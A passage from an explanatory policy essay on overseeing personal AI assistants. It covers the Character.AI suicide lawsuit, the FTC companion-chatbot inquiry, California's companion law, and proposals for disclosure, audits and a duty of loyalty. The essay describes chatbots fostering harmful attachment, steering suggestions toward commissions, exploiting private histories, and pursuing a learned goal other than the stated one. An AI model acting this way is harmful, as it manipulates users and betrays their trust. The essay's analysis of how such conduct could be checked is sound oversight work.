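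Cases about emotional dependence have mostly concerned companion chatbots and children. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that the chatbot's design had drawn him into a harmful attachment. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The order was part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

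California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. An earlier draft restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part. The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for some business and productivity tools. It might cover an assistant that remembers Mara's quarrels and asks how she is feeling, although the assistant's maker would probably describe it as a productivity tool.

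### Outside checks

Most of these laws apply after something has gone wrong. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) recommends letting people personalise models within limits that depend on the risk. Someone outside the company would have to check that an assistant stays within those limits, and there are several proposals for how to do this.

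Disclosure is the cheapest option. For each mode, such as an opt-in coach, the company would publish whether it trains and tests the assistant to complete tasks, earn high user ratings, get subscriptions renewed or improve the wellbeing users report months later. Mara may never read this, and the finance and shopping experiments suggest that warnings do little to protect people from biased advice. A vague label such as "optimised for your wellbeing" could make her trust the assistant more than she should. But journalists and regulators would read the disclosure, and a false statement could give the FTC grounds for a deception case. The disclosure would therefore need to be specific enough for someone to prove it false. Even an honest disclosure would describe only the company's target, and the model may have learned to pursue a different one.

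An audit could test an assistant's behaviour, for instance by comparing its suggestions with and without commissions. Suppose a particular blanket comes first in 30% of runs without a commission and 35% with one. An auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with about 1,400 runs of each version. To audit default settings, the company could randomly assign new users to different defaults and let the auditor see who changes them and who later regrets leaving them unchanged.

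Audits work less well for advice that depends on someone's history. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, points out that people tell assistants extremely private things, so checking real conversations would create serious privacy problems. She also argues that it is hard to hold an assistant solely responsible for content it creates with users, and that requiring it to present a range of views would interfere with free speech. These objections are strongest against audits of opinions. An auditor can count the steps to an off switch, or test for commissions with invented users, without reading anyone's messages or deciding what an assistant should believe. But invented users lack the months of real history that a hypernudge would exploit. Volunteers could donate their records, as they did in the studies of ChatGPT's memory, though they may differ from the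 people most at risk. Audit results would also go out of date whenever the company updated the model.

A more demanding proposal is a legal duty of loyalty, like the one Aguirre and colleagues draw from medicine and law. American investment advisers already have such a duty, which requires them to act in a client's best interest and either eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive data about people should be "information fiduciaries" with similar obligations. If a duty of loyalty applied to assistants, a user could sue over a secretly sponsored suggestion without having to show that it impaired her judgment.

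Lina Khan and David Pozen, two other law professors, objected in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to its users when it also owes duties to shareholders who profit from exploiting those users. They had advertising platforms in mind, and the problem is smaller for an assistant funded entirely by subscriptions. They also worried that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as limits on their business models. Another weakness of the financial version of the duty is that it often accepts disclosure as a remedy.

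An investment adviser also has a narrower job. Clients mostly want more money at a level of risk they can tolerate, whereas a court would have to decide whether Mara's best interest on Thursday was sleep or her sister. A company worried about lawsuits might have its assistant mention her sleep goal every night to have a record of doing so. Lawmakers could avoid many of these problems by defining the duty as a short list of prohibitions: no secret commissions, no training assistants to make people feel they can't leave, and no using what someone said in confidence to sell them things. A court could enforce those without a theory of wellbeing, though they wouldn't stop an assistant from nagging Mara, for her own good, to be in bed by eleven.
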